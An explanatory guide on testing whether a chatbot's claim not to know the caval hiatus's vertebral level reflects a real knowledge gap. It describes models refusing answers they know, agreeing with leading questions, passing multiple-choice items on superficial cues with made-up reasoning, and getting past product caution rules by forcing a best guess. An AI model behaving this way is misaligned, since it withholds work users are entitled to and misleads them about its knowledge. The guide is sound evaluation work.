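Repeated tries are often less independent than they look. Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same question, so twenty identical replies amount to one try. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, points out that GPT-3 could repeat a wrong answer forever at that setting, even if it would almost always find the right one with some randomness and a way of ranking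 its answers. Twenty questions in the same chat are not independent either, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one.

Branwen's rule also needs a correction for facts that are easy to guess. A model that picked at random among the twelve thoracic vertebrae would have an 82% chance of producing "T8" at least once in 20 tries, but only about a 2% chance of producing it five or more times. A tester should therefore look for a clear majority of right answers and give little weight to a single one. Even five in 20 would be weak evidence if the model could use the diaphragm's position at the bottom of the chest to limit its guesses to T8 through T12.

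### Before the first question

The tester should write down the acceptable answers before reading the replies, since someone who decides afterwards may be tempted to adjust the key to fit the result they expected. Because references give the level as T8 or T8–9, a fair key would accept "T8", "the eighth thoracic vertebra" and "T8–9", and set aside a plain "T9" as doubtful.

Replies that give no level need categories too. The tester should count "I don't know", "there is no such structure" and "I can't discuss that" separately, because they point to different causes. *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 declined to answer, saying it had no specialised medical knowledge, the testers discarded the reply and asked again in a new session. This makes sense for measuring an exam score, but a test of claimed ignorance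 needs to keep those replies. The testers typically asked each question five times, which is reasonable for an average over a whole examination. For a single question, five failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

The record for each try should include the date, the product, the model name, the exact question, the full reply, and whether search, memory and reasoning were on. Marcus, an AI entrepreneur, and Davis, a computer scientist, took similar care in reporting 157 tests of GPT-3 from August 2020. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access to the model, ran the tests for them. He ran all but nine at two settings, one with a temperature of zero and one with some randomness, and Marcus and Davis labelled each result with the settings that produced it.

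Testers should also record any notices the product shows. If it shows a fallback notice, a different model wrote the reply, and the tester has found the cause. The lack of a notice is weaker evidence that no fallback occurred, because not every product shows one.

These tests don't cost much. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing one leading model on all 2,150 of their facts at roughly $500, or about 23 cents a fact, with ten questions per fact and eight answers to each question. For a user with an ordinary chat window, testing mostly takes patience.

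### Repeating and rewording the question

The first test is to ask the original question, "At what vertebral level is the caval hiatus?", in 20 new chats with search and memory off. If the chatbot answers "I don't know" in 12 of them and "T8" in the other eight, its claim of ignorance was false and its threshold for answering is unstable. Answers that name many different levels suggest guessing. If it answers "T10" every time, the problem is a consistent error, and the model may have learned the wrong level or may be confusing this opening with the one for the oesophagus. The consistency measure can quantify how much the replies vary, for comparison with replies to the reworded questions.

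Twenty replies of "I don't know" make it less likely that the first denial was a chance result of sampling, but they don't rule out any of the five explanations.

The next step is to reword the question without changing its content, for example "Which vertebra is level with the caval hiatus?" This may make little difference with a strong model. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests across 13 models. The tests compared overall patterns of scores, so results for individual facts could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Two or three rewordings are probably enough. If one repeatedly gets the right answer while the original keeps failing, prompt sensitivity is the best explanation.

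Changing the name of the structure is more promising. The tester can ask about the "caval opening", the "caval foramen", the "vena caval opening" and the "vena caval foramen", again in separate chats. The word "hiatus" might cause errors because the familiar hiatus hernia occurs at the oesophageal opening, two vertebrae lower. If the model answers T8 for the foramen but claims ignorance of the hiatus, it has the anatomical information but lacks or fails to use one of the names.

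Synonyms can also give help that the original question did not. "Vena caval foramen" contains the full name of the vein, whereas "caval hiatus" has only an adjective. A tester can use this difference by asking, "At what level does the inferior vena cava pass through the diaphragm?" If the model answers correctly but fails under every name for the opening, it has learned where the vein goes but not what the opening is called. That is a real gap, though much smaller than the denial suggested.

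### Asking for a best guess

When a chatbot says "I don't know," the simplest test is to require an answer anyway, with a prompt such as "If you are unsure, give your single best guess at the vertebral level." Pan and colleagues did this on a large scale to calculate the Refusal Index.

If the guess is T8 in nearly every new chat, the model had learned the fact and abstained by mistake. Guesses spread over several levels suggest that it never learned the fact or learned it only very weakly. A tendency towards T8, say in seven chats out of 20, is harder to interpret, because the model may have half learned the fact or only be guessing among the lower vertebrae.

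Asking the chatbot how confident it is would be quicker but less informative. Pan and colleagues compared three ways of estimating Qwen3-32B's confidence in its answers. They gave different results, and only the one that involved asking repeatedly showed that the model was overconfident.

Asking for a guess can also get past some rules. A chatbot instructed to be careful with medical questions might decline a plain question but answer when the user accepts that the answer is a guess. This hardly matters for the caval hiatus, but with a question about genital anatomy, it could make a refusal caused by a rule look like a mistaken abstention.

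If the guesses fail, the tester should try again with reasoning switched on. Calderon and colleagues found that the leading models could produce 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning first. An answer that appears only with reasoning points to a recall failure, unless the written reasoning shows the model working out the vertebral level from other facts, such as the number of letters in "vena cava".

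### Asking in reverse

"Which major opening of the diaphragm lies at T8?" tests the same fact in reverse. If the model answers only one of the two questions, it has stored the fact but has trouble recalling it. However, there are only three major openings, so a model that can list them will guess correctly a third of the time. The reverse question must also be asked in a separate chat because it states the level, which is the answer to the original question.

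A second pair of questions is harder to answer by guessing. According to Radiopaedia and UNLV, the right phrenic nerve, which helps to control the diaphragm, passes through the caval hiatus beside the vein. The tester can ask which nerve passes through the caval hiatus and, in another chat, which opening the right phrenic nerve uses. The tester can also ask about the left phrenic nerve, since a guessing model may give it the same route. Jones and colleagues note that it pierces the diaphragm directly on its own side. A model that gives the correct route for both nerves is very unlikely to be guessing.

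These questions test a related fact, not the level itself, so a chatbot could answer them all correctly without having learned the number. They do show whether it recognises the structure, which LLaMA-70B reportedly failed to do in the blogger's original test.

### Offering a list of answers

Forced choice comes late in the sequence because it shows the model the right answer. The tester asks the chatbot to pick one of four levels and changes their order each time. Calderon and colleagues asked each such question eight times and put the correct answer in each position twice. A model that always chose the first option would get two of the eight right, and one that guessed at random would get six or more right only about 0.4% of the time.

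The test measures whether the model can recognise the answer. If it picks T8 every time, a knowledge gap is unlikely, but the result does not show whether the model failed to recall the answer to the open question or wrongly declined to give it. If it repeatedly fails to pick T8, that is stronger evidence of a gap than any number of failures on the open question, because the model did not have to recall the answer.

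However, models can do well on a list of questions without knowing the subject. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test about the Glianorex, an organ invented by a physician. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote textbooks about it and 488 four-option questions. Models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 64%. Two physicians answered 100 of the questions and each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. The models seemed to rely on superficial cues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning.

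Language models had written those questions, which may have made the cues easier for other models to pick up, and the main comparison included no models newer than GPT-4o's generation. But *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with real medical examinations, including a set of anatomy questions. Some leading models chose the official answer more than half the time when they saw the options without the question. They may have exploited patterns in the options, and they may have seen some of the questions before, since the questions are public.

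A list of vertebrae offers fewer cues than a list of sentences, but the choice of wrong answers still matters. If the options are T8, T10, T12 and L1, a model that knows the levels of the diaphragm's other two openings can rule out T10 and T12, leaving an even chance of guessing T8. If the wrong answers are T5, T6 and T7, a model that knows only that the diaphragm is low in the chest will choose T8 without knowing the exact level. It is best to use both lists and leave out T9, which some references would partly accept.

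Two changes make the test harder to pass by luck. First, the tester can show the model the four levels without the question and ask which is most likely to be the answer in an anatomy exam. If the model picks T8 there too, picking it in the real test is little evidence that it knows the answer. Second, the tester can use a method from Cocchieri and colleagues and replace the correct option, T8, with "None of the provided options". A model that knows the level should then choose those words.

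A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can also mislead, especially with a small model. Cocchieri and colleagues found that smaller models often did better when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, so the format may be causing the wrong answer.

Leading questions are worse tests than lists. If a user asks "Isn't the caval hiatus at T8?" and the chatbot says yes, it may only be agreeing. A user who has already asked this can check by opening a new chat and asking "Isn't the caval hiatus at T10?" If the chatbot says yes again, neither reply shows whether it knows the answer.

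### Neighbouring facts and invented terms

The tester can also ask about the oesophageal opening, at T10, and the aortic opening, at T12. A chatbot that gives both levels but says it does not know the level for the vena cava has a problem with one fact or one name. If it says it does not know any of the three, the cause is probably broader, such as a very small model, a general habit of declining medical questions, or instructions from the company that runs the product. The tester should again use separate chats, because a model that has just written "T10" and "T12" may get to T8 by completing the memory aid.

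Asking a closely related question can also show that a correct answer did not reflect knowledge. In 2022, Davis asked GPT-3 whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024. It correctly answered yes, but it gave the same answer for 7 April, when there was no eclipse. If a chatbot puts the caval hiatus at T8, the tester should check that it does not put the oesophageal opening there too.

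The last control is a made-up anatomical term. The tester might ask for the vertebral level of the "splenic hiatus" of the diaphragm. No such opening exists, because the spleen's blood vessels stay below the diaphragm, but the name sounds as plausible as the real ones. A quick web search should confirm that nobody uses the term for something else. The Glianorex, an organ made up for a study, would be a poor choice by now because newer models may have been trained on that study.

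A good reply about the invented splenic hiatus says that no such opening exists, or that the model does not recognise the term. If the chatbot gives a level for it instead, it can make up levels for diaphragm openings, and the tester should trust its other answers less. If it replies "I don't know" to both the real and the invented term, its reply does not depend on whether the structure exists, which weakens the case that the reply reflects missing knowledge. In Davis's test, GPT-3 distinguished crudely between real and invented things, answering "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster.

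A chatbot may also say, in the same words, that neither the caval hiatus nor the invented structure exists. This suggests that it either does not recognize the name "caval hiatus" or does not know the structure, and its answers about the synonyms should show which.

### The same model in another product

If every test in one product fails, the tester can ask the same model the original question elsewhere. The best place is usually the developer's API, where the tester can leave out the hidden instructions that most products add. An answer of T8 there, after 20 denials in a homework app, suggests that the app's instructions or filters caused the denials.

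An answer from the second product is strong evidence of a rule in the first only when the record shows that both used the same model version and settings. Companies sometimes use one name for several versions, and a product may send easy questions to a cheaper model without notifying the user. Search may also be on in one product and off in the other. If both products deny knowing the answer, a rule is still possible, because the developer may have trained the model to decline or may apply the same classifier to every product.

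### Combining the results

No single test separates all the explanations, but two imperfect tests together can narrow them down considerably. The probabilities in this example are invented. A chatbot says it does not know the level of the caval hiatus. Rewording the question and using synonyms made no difference, and nothing suggests a rule against answering. The tester therefore considers only a knowledge gap, a recall failure and a mistaken abstention, and initially treats them as equally likely. The chatbot then picks T8 from a list of four levels, and in a new chat gives T8 as its best guess.

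| | Knowledge gap | Recall failure | Mistaken abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a correct forced choice | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability after a correct forced choice | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Chance of a correct best guess | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both results | 1% | 23% | 76% |

To update the probabilities, the tester multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of the result under that explanation, then divides by the total so that they add up to 100%. The three explanations start out equally likely, so the probability of a knowledge gap after the forced choice is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.8 + 0.9), or 13%. After both results, it is (0.25 × 0.05) / (0.0125 + 0.24 + 0.81), or about 1%.

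The correct forced-choice answer was evidence against a knowledge gap but barely distinguished a recall failure from mistaken abstention. The correct best guess did distinguish them, because a model with a recall failure would usually have guessed wrong. If only the best guess had been wrong, a recall failure would have been the most likely explanation at 63%, followed by a knowledge gap at 27% and mistaken abstention at 10%. If both answers had been wrong, the probability of a knowledge gap would have been 83%.

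The starting probabilities matter less than one might expect. A tester who gave the gap 80% and the other explanations 10% each would still end with only 9% for the gap. The forced-choice figure is more doubtful. If models without the knowledge could pick the right level 64% of the time, as they did with the Glianorex, a correct choice would leave the probability of a gap at 27% instead of 13%. The 0.05 chance of a correct blind guess is also low for this fact. One in five is fairer for a model that knows roughly where the diaphragm is, and it would bring the final probability of a gap to about 5%.

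The calculation also assumes that, under each explanation, the result of one test does not change the probability of the other's result. This is false if the tester asks for the best guess in the same chat as the list, because the model can repeat the level it has just chosen. The second answer would then add no evidence, and the probabilities should stay at 13%, 41% and 46%. Separate chats reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a model that tends to pick T8 for some bad reason, perhaps because the number often appears near the word "diaphragm", will tend to pick it in both tests. For the same reason, a tester should not count 20 correct forced choices as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

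### What access to the weights adds

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate the probability that the model assigns to "T8" and to other wordings of the answer. If the total is 1%, a tester who asks 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the answer, but the calculation will still detect it.

Researchers can also train probes on the model's internal activity, or weaken the features that lead it to decline and see whether it then answers. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists studies that have detected signs of factual accuracy in several parts of a model. If a developer has published both the pretrained and chat versions, a researcher can give the pretrained one a textbook passage that stops just before the spinal level. If it continues with "T8" while the chat version claims ignorance, post-training is the likely cause of the denial.

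Branwen's asymmetry still holds in a weaker form. A successful probe is evidence that the model contains the information, but a probe may fail only because the researchers looked in the wrong place or for too simple a pattern.

Someone testing from outside can establish less. Questions cannot distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but no prompt can retrieve, though the difference doesn't matter to a user who needs the answer. Outside tests also cannot show whether a model abstains because of its training examples or because of an unfamiliar name, and they cannot rule out that the company has secretly weakened its answers on a subject. Each result describes the product only on the day of the test, since the company can change the model or its instructions at any time.

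The blogger's test of the caval hiatus will therefore probably stay unresolved. Meta has released the weights of many of its LLaMA models, so someone could still run the whole sequence on one of that size. That would show what information the model contains, but not why it replied as it did that day.

The table shows the results each explanation should usually produce when a chatbot is asked about the caval hiatus. Causes can combine, so a chatbot may fit two rows.

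| Explanation | Original question, repeated | Other wordings and names | Best guess | Forced choice | Same model in another product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | "I don't know" or scattered levels | No improvement | Scattered levels | No better than with the question hidden | No change |
| Recall failure | "I don't know" or a wrong level | Little improvement, though reasoning or a reversed question may work | Sometimes T8 | Mostly T8 | No change |
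| Prompt sensitivity | Mostly fails | T8 under at least one wording or name | T8 under the wording or name that works | Often T8, especially under the wording or name that works | No change |
| Mistaken abstention | Mostly "I don't know", perhaps T8 now and then | Mostly "I don't know" | Mostly T8 | Mostly T8 | May improve without instructions that encourage caution |
| Rule-based refusal | A notice, a phrase about policy or "I don't know" | No improvement unless the new wording avoids the trigger | Usually another refusal | Usually another refusal | T8 if the rule belongs to the first product |
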